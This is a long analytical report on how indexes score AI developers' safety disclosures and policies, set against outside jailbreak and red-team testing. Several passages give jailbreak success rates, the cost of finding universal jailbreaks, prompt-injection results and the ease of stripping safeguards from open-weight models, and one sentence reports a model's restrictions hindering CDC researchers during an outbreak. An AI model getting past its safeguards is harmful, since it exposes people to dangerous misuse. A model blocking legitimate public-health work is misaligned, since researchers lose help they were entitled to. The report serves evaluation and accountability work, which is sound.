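# Scoring AI developers on safety: public disclosure compared with technical testing

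## What an index of AI developers can and cannot score

Several organisations publish indexes of the companies that build large AI models. An index gives each company a single number or letter, combined from many smaller judgements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, 14. These scores measure how much each company discloses about its models, including details such as the water that a training run consumed. A company can disclose a great deal about a safeguard that fails, so the scores do not show whose safeguards work, which is probably what a buyer, a journalist or a regulator wants to know.

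A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Refusal training, for instance, changes the model so that it declines certain requests. A misuse filter is separate software that blocks dangerous prompts from users or dangerous answers from the model. Weight security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief with a copy could run it without the filter. Limits on internal use restrict what a developer's own staff, and the AI agents they run, may do with a model inside the company. An outsider with an ordinary account can test refusal training and filters by trying to get past them, but cannot see weight security or internal limits, so the public evidence for those two is nearly always the company's own statements.

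An indicator is one question in an index, with a rule for awarding points, and the rubric is the full set of rules for turning evidence into points or grades. Small differences in wording change what a point means. Wan and colleagues define each of their 100 indicators with a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Under their indicator on model theft, a developer earns credit for disclosing the security measures it uses to prevent unauthorised copying of the weights. A company that openly describes weak security could in principle earn the point, while one with strong security would miss it by disclosing nothing. Their indicator on the efficacy of mitigations is closer to what a buyer wants to know, because the developer has to measure the effect of its safeguards and publish the result, but the definition doesn't set a level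 the result has to reach.

Scorers compute a disclosure-based score from what a developer has said, without checking whether its statements are true or its safeguards work. The Brazilian magazine Exame made much the same point in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), adding that a system can perform well with little transparency, or poorly with a lot of it.

### Six kinds of evidence

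Under any rubric, evidence about a safeguard comes in six kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest: a promise, a description of what the developer implemented, a result the developer reports, a result from an outside tester, a claim that somebody has checked with inside access, and the record of incidents. A filter against biological misuse can illustrate all six. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the usual form as software that detects and blocks suspicious queries or substitutes a set "safe" response, alongside general monitoring of accounts and programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities.

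Public promises are one kind of evidence about a developer's safety. On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four voluntary commitments, one of which is to implement internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment. A pledge to filter biological requests would be the same sort of evidence. It would show what the company is willing to say in public, which is useful if the company later falls short and has to explain itself, but not whether the filter exists or how long the pledge will last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports an expert panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached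 specified danger thresholds.

A description goes further, since it concerns something the company claims to have built. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI combines model training, enforcement against accounts and additional safety checks for sensitive biological queries. If that is accurate, the checks exist and the reader knows roughly where they sit among the other layers, but not what share of dangerous requests they catch or what share of harmless ones they block. A test of misuse alone would not measure the second share, because a filter that blocked all biology queries would score well on it. The article also reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during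 a hantavirus outbreak.

Suppose the developer next reports that the filter stopped 98 of 100 dangerous requests (an invented figure). It does so in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer chose the requests, decided how hard the attackers would try, judged what counted as a failure and was free not to publish the result. Readers also cannot compare the 98 with another company's 95, because the two companies ran different tests. Wan and colleagues found that developers evaluate their flagship models extensively but often give limited insight into their methods and too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the work.

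An outside tester can avoid most of these difficulties by running the same attacks on every developer's models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 54 models on its benchmark for biological misuse safeguards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. It measures how often a jailbreak, an input crafted to get around the safeguards, succeeds within one attempt. The rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

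Those figures are small for a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of a break, the chance of at least one break in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which after ten attempts is about 25% for Astra and 47% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a persistent attacker learns from refusals and a well-defended model may resist a whole family of attacks, so these percentages only illustrate how much the result depends on whether single or repeated attempts are counted. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker showed biological and chemical safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

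An outside test also usually leaves unknown which safeguard caused a refusal and how much risk a successful break creates. A tester who gets a refusal can't tell whether the filter or the refusal training produced it, so a good result is little evidence about the filter. A tester who does break the safeguards is still far from having a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway that still requires materials, laboratory work and release, and says the end-to-end risk is really hard to test.

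With inside access, an evaluator could check some things that an outside tester has to guess. By reading the filter's settings and logs, the evaluator could confirm that it runs everywhere customers can reach the model, that the version in service is the one the developer tested, and that somebody acts on the alerts. The evaluator still could not rule out an attack that nobody has thought of, or a change of settings after the visit. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would embed external evaluators with "employee-like access", which counts as a promise for scoring purposes.

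The last evidence to consider is the record of incidents involving real users. No benchmark score outweighs a documented case in which a user asked for dangerous information and received it. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade. Experts who later examined some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved.

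Incidents should rank first as evidence that a developer's safeguards have failed, but a clean record is much weaker evidence that they work, perhaps weaker than a decent outside test. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare with or without AI. A developer with a useless filter would therefore most likely have a record free of attacks too. Because the companies hold the logs, much of the incident record is also a form of disclosure, and a developer that looks for misuse and reports it will seem worse than one that never looks.

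### Open, well-governed, effective

Scores tend to conflate three properties of a developer. Openness is how much it makes public. Policy quality is how well it has written its rules and commitments, judged by whether they name the dangers, set thresholds and specify who decides. Effectiveness is whether its safeguards prevent what they should. Some developers have all three properties and some have none, but this pattern is not reliable enough for a reader to infer one property from another.

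People call a developer "open" if it lets anyone download its model's weights or if it tells the public how it made the model. A developer can do the first without doing much of the second. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Among the developers of open models that Wan and colleagues scored, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

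Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a weak safeguard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. According to iAfrica, it gave way within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, against 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. The transparency index did not cover Nvidia, so this result bears on open weights, not on high disclosure scores. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and a developer can no longer enforce its controls once it has released such a model. IBM's score of 95 is compatible with either strong or weak safeguards, and no comparable test result shows which it has.

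OpenAI comes nearest to the opposite case, a less open developer whose safeguards test well. Among the six companies scored in all three editions of the transparency index, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and second-to-last in 2025. Yet when the security research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models in July 2026, it found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one above $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at roughly $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost differs more than fiftyfold, although Wan and colleagues place both companies in the same middle group for transparency.

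The comparison is loose because the transparency scores are for older models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 for Google. "Secretive" would also be too strong a word for a company in the middle of the table. Low transparency and poor results in technical testing can also occur together. xAI scored 14 for transparency, and FAR.AI needed only about $58 to break Grok 4.5.

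A developer's practice can also differ from its published policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an expert panel, reports that Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably for quality, but that the company undermines it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Someone who read only the policy would misjudge what Meta employees can safely say. The index also contains a rough example of a developer doing better in practice than its published policies suggest. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold) and got a D- in that domain, where Meta got a C-. In the current harms domain, which includes the safety benchmarks, Alibaba Cloud got a C- and Meta a D-. This reversal is only suggestive because the domain also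 covers privacy, watermarking and military use, but the panel did single out Alibaba Cloud's benchmark performance as stronger than expected.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers described a persistent gap between companies' published governance frameworks and their actual safety practices. The 2026 edition calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

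### The main indices

The main scoring efforts draw on different parts of the evidence. The French nonprofit SaferAI rates safety frameworks. On its scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that a framework does not mention a principle and 100% means exemplary implementation, although SaferAI is reviewing the framework's text. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also scores frameworks, applying 65 weighted criteria to twelve providers. AI Lab Watch is a scoring website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024. An academic study scores the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, before the accord of September 2026.

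| Index | Who runs it | What it scores | Evidence | Latest known edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | Disclosure by 13 companies, on 100 indicators | Companies' own transparency reports; public documents | December 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with seven outside reviewers | Safety practices of nine companies, on 37 indicators | Public documents, a company survey, benchmark results | Summer 2026 |
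| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Published safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | The frameworks' text | July 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | What companies do about extreme risks | Public information | Website, opened 2024 |
| Scoring of the White House commitments | Academic researchers | Whether companies show that they keep their pledges | Public disclosures | 2025 |

Only the AI Safety Index makes substantial use of technical tests, and it averages their results with many other measures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

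Either of the two largest indices could plausibly have published a new edition at the end of 2026, since both had done so in December 2025. The transparency index came out on 9 December, the date on Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and the institute released its winter grades the same month. But on 13 October 2026 Exame was still presenting the 2025 transparency results as current, and news coverage from October onwards did not report a successor to the Summer 2026 grades. An edition becomes less useful as developers release new models. xAI's transparency score of 14 is for Grok 3, but by late 2026 Gray Swan was testing Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's tracker was the notable new release of those months, with 17 benchmarks, 78 model reports and no points for disclosure.

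## Counting disclosures: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers published the first edition in October 2023, the second in May 2024 and the third in December 2025. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the journal version of the first edition, describes the index as a composite index. Its 100 indicators are yes-or-no questions worth one point each, so a company earns as much for publishing the carbon emissions of a training run as for publishing evidence that its safeguards work.

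### From question to score

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues sorted the 100 indicators by stage. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model: training data, the people who label it, computing power, energy and money. Thirty "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, mitigations (safeguards) and how the company releases it. The other 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the usage policy forbids and how the company handles misuse. The team drafted the indicators between January and March 2025, and outside researchers and an advisory board then reviewed them.

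In late April the team contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team itself wrote reports for six others that seemed too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten got no score, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which had declined. Companies' reasons for declining included being too busy and not being an AI developer. A company that doesn't take part may therefore get a low score, like xAI, or none, like Microsoft, and readers can't judge a company by its absence from the table.

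For its own six reports, the team searched company websites, model documentation, code repositories, research papers and regulatory filings. It also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, over the same sources. On average, the agent missed information that the human searchers had found on 8 indicators per company and found additional information on 13. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people checked its findings and decided every score. The team accepts only a company's own official communications as evidence, which excludes any press investigation or outside test that shows a safeguard failing, regardless of its quality.

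Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people who each said yes at random 41% of the time, the rate in the final scores, would agree on about 52% of the pairs. The actual rate is still good, and it suggests that the rules are clear enough for different readers to apply in the same way. It doesn't show that the disclosures are true, because both scorers worked from the same company text.

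The scorers can be strict. For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the 13 scored reports, gives the question, Anthropic's disclosure, the score and the scorers' reason. Anthropic wrote that it cleaned its training data by several methods, "including deduplication and classification". The scorers gave no point, partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. A zero can therefore mean either partial disclosure or none, and a reader who cares about a particular safeguard will learn more from its row in the scored report than from the company's total.

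In August and September the companies received their provisional scores and had a week for a first reply. Many answered at length, by email and in meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19. The 9.71 average probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, because whole-number gains can average 9.71 across seven companies (68 points in total) but not across thirteen. If so, a little under a fifth of those seven companies' final average of 54 came from this last round. A company can gain a point in those weeks by explaining a safeguard better, without improving the safeguard itself.

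### Three indicators on safeguards

The mitigations efficacy indicator covers post-training mitigations, the safeguards a developer builds into a model after the main training run, and sets no minimum result. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point in 2025 by publishing measurements of their mitigations' effects. Such measurements are hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the model behaves both with and without the mitigation. In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model answers 4% of dangerous requests. The mitigation has a large effect if the model answered 60% of them before, but almost none if it answered 5%, in which case the model may never have known the answers.

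The word "impact" in the definition arguably calls for both figures, but the position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that leading developers rarely evaluate both versions of a model, have no standard method and often report results too vague to inform policy. None of the 13 companies earned a separate indicator for publishing the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the evaluation of mitigations, so outsiders can't easily supply the missing figures and readers have to trust the three companies' results.

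The efficacy indicator is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only post-training mitigations. Safeguards around a product, such as a misuse filter, seem to count as downstream mitigations. Companies earn points in that category for disclosing or offering protections, but no indicator covers how well those protections work. A filter may be a developer's most important safeguard against biological misuse, yet under these definitions the developer would get no clear credit for showing that it works.

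Eight companies earned the point for disclosing how they prevent theft of a model's weights. The published results for each group of indicators imply that they were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. IBM and AI21 Labs let anyone download the weights of the models that the team scored. Preventing theft may have mattered before those models were released, but it matters little now that the weights are public. The point still adds as much to IBM's total as to that of Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed.

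A common worry about this indicator is that describing security measures helps thieves. Wan and colleagues reply that a company can give the required detail with little or no loss of security, and that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn the point, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other things. This is a fair answer, but if a description is too general to help a thief, readers probably can't use it to judge whether a theft would succeed.

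The indicator on external risk evaluation gives a point to developers that disclose which parties they have contracted to evaluate their model's risks. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point. A list of names is enough. The names are useful because a journalist can ask the evaluators what they did. But the point doesn't establish what the evaluators tested, how much time and access they had, what they found or whether the developer changed anything as a result. The developer also chose the evaluators, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about how independent such evaluators are and a lack of common standards for their work.

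Even a disclosure full of numbers can be hard to use. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM supplied scores for seven kinds of harm under a framework called ATTAQ, where higher is better. The scores ranged from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. A reader can't tell from 0.81 how often a determined user could extract somebody's private data. The results quoted in the paper are also for Granite 3.0, while the team scored Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship model.

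### Points for missing information

In 2025 the team began to award some points to companies that don't have the relevant information. For instance, a developer that trains its models on rented computers may depend on the cloud company for energy figures. It now earns the point if it discloses that it lacks the figures and names the cloud company. A developer whose contracts forbid disclosure generally earns the point too, if it is clear about that obligation.

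Anthropic's scored report contains two cases where the rule leads to odd results. One is the indicator on payment for licensed data, where a developer can earn the point by either describing the payment terms or stating that its contracts prohibit it from doing so. Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary. The scorers gave it no point, noting that it had not claimed a contractual ban. Anthropic would have earned the point by claiming one, even though the public would have learned nothing more about the payments.

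The other case concerns the people who produce training data. A developer can earn that point by disclosing their pay, location and protections, or by disclosing that it is not aware of these practices. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic had published "significant information" about protections, including wellbeing standards for crowd workers, but nothing about pay. It scored zero, although a company that said it was unaware of all these practices would have scored one.

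The rule is reasonable because developers that rent their computers would otherwise lose points for something outside their control, and regulators can learn from the disclosure who holds the figures. However, it makes the total harder to interpret, because a developer can earn a point either by disclosing a fact or by stating that somebody else has it. Writer earned all five points for usage data, although no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had disclosed that they do not get this information from the customers who deploy their models, so at least one of Writer's five points probably came from the rule. The rule probably affects the safeguard indicators less, since a developer can hardly claim not to know about its own refusal training.

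### How much of the score concerns safeguards

On a strict count, ten of the 100 indicators concern safeguards. Five, grouped as Model Mitigations, cover which mitigations the company uses, which risk each one addresses, how effective they are, whether the evaluation of their effectiveness can be reproduced, and protection against theft. The other five, grouped as Downstream Mitigations, cover protections in the company's own products, protections for outside developers and for business customers, ways of detecting machine-generated content, and guidance on responsible use.

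A generous count would add the five indicators on risks, seven on monitoring after release (bug bounties and incident reports, for example), four on rules for the model's behaviour, five on the usage policy, three on accountability, and those on risk thresholds and staged release. That makes 36, some only loosely related to preventing harm. The other 64 cover topics such as training data, computing power, customers and the organisation chart.

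A company that disclosed everything except its safeguards would therefore score 64 on the generous count and 90 on the strict one. A score of 64 would have placed it fourth in 2025, two points behind AI21 Labs and 18 ahead of Anthropic. A company that disclosed everything about its safeguards and nothing else would have scored 36 on the generous count, below the average.

The table below converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for the two mitigation groups into points. One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta fit the published average.

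| Company | Who wrote the report | Total (of 100) | Model Mitigations (of 5) | Downstream Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 95 | 4 | 5 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | 2 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Index team | 46 | 4 | 5 |
| Google | Company | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Index team | 32 | 1 | 0 |
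| Meta | Company | 31 | 0 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Index team | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | Index team | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Midjourney | Index team | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | Index team | 14 | 0 | 2 |

IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI each score nine out of ten on the safeguard indicators, although their total scores are 95, 46 and 35. IBM's 60-point lead over OpenAI comes entirely from other indicators. At least 31 of those points come from the upstream indicators, where IBM earned all 34 points and OpenAI no more than three. Mistral is third from the bottom overall, but it scores higher than Meta and much higher than DeepSeek on the safeguard indicators. The totals are therefore misleading in several cases as a measure of how much these companies disclose about safeguards, which is a separate question from whether the safeguards work.

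xAI and Midjourney are at the bottom of the table. Stanford HAI wrote that they share no information about their models' risks or how they mitigate them. This is true for the Risks and Model Mitigations groups, where both scored zero, but each earned two of the five points for downstream mitigations.

On average, companies earned 75% of the available points for downstream mitigations, 37% for model mitigations and 32% for risks. In the two lower-scoring groups, more companies named risks and mitigations than published evaluations of them. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed which risks they had considered, but only four published an evaluation of those risks when they released the model. Eight listed their mitigations, five matched them to particular risks, three published evaluations of how well they worked, and none made those evaluations reproducible. Twelve companies published evaluations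 of what their models can do. According to the paper, companies disclose more about capabilities because those results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

Only two of the 100 indicators, efficacy and the reproducibility of its evaluation, require evidence that a safeguard works. In 2025, the 13 companies earned 529 points in total, including three for such evidence.

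### Comparing the editions

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These figures don't necessarily show a rise and fall in openness, because the researchers changed how they gathered evidence for the second edition and what they asked for in the third.

In 2023 the team collected public information on ten companies. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. These reports could include information the companies had never published before, and did so for 16.6 indicators on average. This accounts for much of the rise in scores. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha got roughly half of their points from the new information. Some of it was modest, such as several companies' statements that they don't use human labour to create training data.

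For 2025 the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from the old set and wrote 55 new ones. It made several stricter because the old versions gave points for useless answers. A developer could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell to 30%, from 74% the year before.

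The set of companies also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall in the index's average score. The nine companies that appear in both editions lost an average of between five and a little over six points, calculated from the published changes. Seven of them lost points, including Mistral, which fell by 37, and Meta, which fell by 29, while Writer gained 16 and IBM gained 31. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average loss for the nine companies reflects real changes in openness, but also stricter questions and the fact that Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

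Some companies disclosed less on the same subject in 2025 than in 2024, which is better evidence of a decline because it is hard to explain as an effect of the method. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour that Llama 2 should avoid, but published no such list for Llama 4.

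One of them directly concerns a safeguard, OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy. In 2024 OpenAI's account of this enforcement, from the GPT-4 system card, described human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. In 2025 the corresponding passage, from the o3 system card, was much sparser and mentioned that the model can refuse to use the image generator if it detects a request that may break the rules. OpenAI has continued to ban accounts, as the cases involving biological weapons show, and the shorter description is not evidence that it reduced its enforcement.

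### Effort, incentives and objections

Wan and colleagues present the index as a measure of transparency, not safety. They argue that benchmarks describe the technology, and that someone should also measure the companies whose decisions shape it. Outsiders need information to hold companies to account, limit harm and keep markets competitive. The researchers also hope that scoring companies will make them disclose more, and there is some evidence that it does. An earlier study of voluntary commitments to the White House found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about the security of their model weights by the end of 2024. Some companies then made new disclosures on the subject for the 2025 index.

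The Foundation Model Transparency Index team also acknowledges that a company's score depends on the effort it puts in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. The paper attributes this gap mainly to companies' ability to disclose information that no outsider could find. IBM tailored its report to the rubric more than any other company, and almost all its answers follow the format of the sample answers the team supplied.

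Companies that decline to write a report may score lower because they are more secretive. To check this, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as open weights or a change log, so it makes no difference who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a gap of about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 for the whole index. Six indicators are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that general secrecy explains a good part of the difference and that effort may explain less than the paper implies.

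A company's customers also seem to affect its score. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the training data came from before signing a contract. Someone using a chatbot at home has little use for that information. A high score may therefore reflect who a company's customers are more than how much the company cares about preventing harm.

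Companies have objected to parts of the index. Anthropic's scored report includes the remark that disclosing the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This is a weak objection to a transparency index, since authors and publishers have good reason to want a list of those sources. The remark is correct about safeguards, though, because nobody can tell from such a list whether the model will refuse a dangerous request.

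Google raised the more serious objection that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and training data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help bad actors reverse-engineer its work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index answers such objections in general terms, arguing that secrecy must be largely a choice because scores vary widely and IBM disclosed everything upstream. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on its flagship model has more to lose from disclosure. The paper itself notes that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing power.

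The researchers disclose connections with some of the companies they score. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The researchers say the partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can judge for themselves by going through IBM's 95 points and the scorers' reason for each.

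Wan and colleagues expect scores to improve in the 2026 edition, at least for training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on, and the team aligned its 2025 indicators with the official template for that summary. If so, companies will gain points for publishing what the law requires, whether or not their safeguards have improved.

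## Rating safety policies and promises

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research nonprofit introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and twelve developers have since published one. METR compares the frameworks without grading them, while SaferAI assigns grades that anyone can check against the published frameworks.

### How SaferAI grades a framework

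Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain SaferAI's method and publish its scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

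Much of the scheme depends on if-then pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that a safeguard is strong enough. When a model crosses the danger threshold, the developer has to meet the matching safeguard threshold, and should stop development or deployment until it does.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). One researcher initially scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything. The team read just over 100 pages of policy and published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

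OpenAI's scores on risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, show how SaferAI grades a written policy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It got 50% on whether a company describes its tolerance at least in words. It got 10% on whether a company attaches probabilities to its scenarios, because it doesn't state the probability of severe harm that it would accept. Like every other company rated, it got zero on whether a company expresses its tolerance fully in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability.

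The three scores average 20% and carry 80% of the weight for setting a tolerance. The other 20% goes to the process for choosing the tolerance, where OpenAI scored zero, so its score for setting a tolerance is 16%. Setting a tolerance is 35% of its dimension, and that dimension is 25% of the total, so the passage contributes 0.16 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 1.4 points, to OpenAI's overall score of 33.

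If OpenAI added a sentence naming a maximum yearly probability of such harm, and SaferAI gave it full marks on the two numerical criteria, OpenAI would gain about 4.4 points and overtake Anthropic without changing any safeguards.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
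| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

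Moving a company from 50% to 75% on the criterion about describing tolerance in words changes its total by about 0.6 points, so two borderline judgements of that kind could reverse the order of the top two companies. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. A company that takes advice from the people who set the criteria will tend to meet more of them even if it is scored fairly, so the connection doesn't prove favouritism.

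Scores on individual criteria are more informative about safeguards than the totals. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Three criteria cover proof that safeguards are sufficient, one each for security, misuse and loss of control, and together they carry 5% of the total weight. The highest score for proof about misuse safeguards was 25%, which six companies received. The graders looked only at the policies, so "proof" here means a passage about how the company tests or will test its safeguards.

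Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI got zero for stating that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". xAI may well encrypt its model weights too. The gap between the scores measures how much each company wrote, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can also score well for defining thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an auditor without the necessary expertise.

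The paper also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best passage any of the twelve had written on each criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall, compared with a median score of 18%. It is 75% for governance, where companies can borrow from banks and nuclear operators, and 28% for risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet. The 28% is probably too low. It equals OpenAI's own score for risk analysis, but the imaginary company would do better than OpenAI by using G42's passage on how secure its models need to be, which scored 90% to OpenAI's 10%. The scores for the separate criteria suggest a ceiling of about 40% for risk analysis and 54% overall. The governance ceiling is still much higher, but the gap is smaller than the paper suggests.

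Many of the best passages come from companies that are not building the most capable models. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta scored highest. G42, for instance, scored 90% for promising that outside auditors will check every year whether it complies with its framework. Leading developers could perhaps copy this, although an ambitious policy is easier to write when nobody expects the company's next model to trigger it.

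### Other yardsticks, other grades

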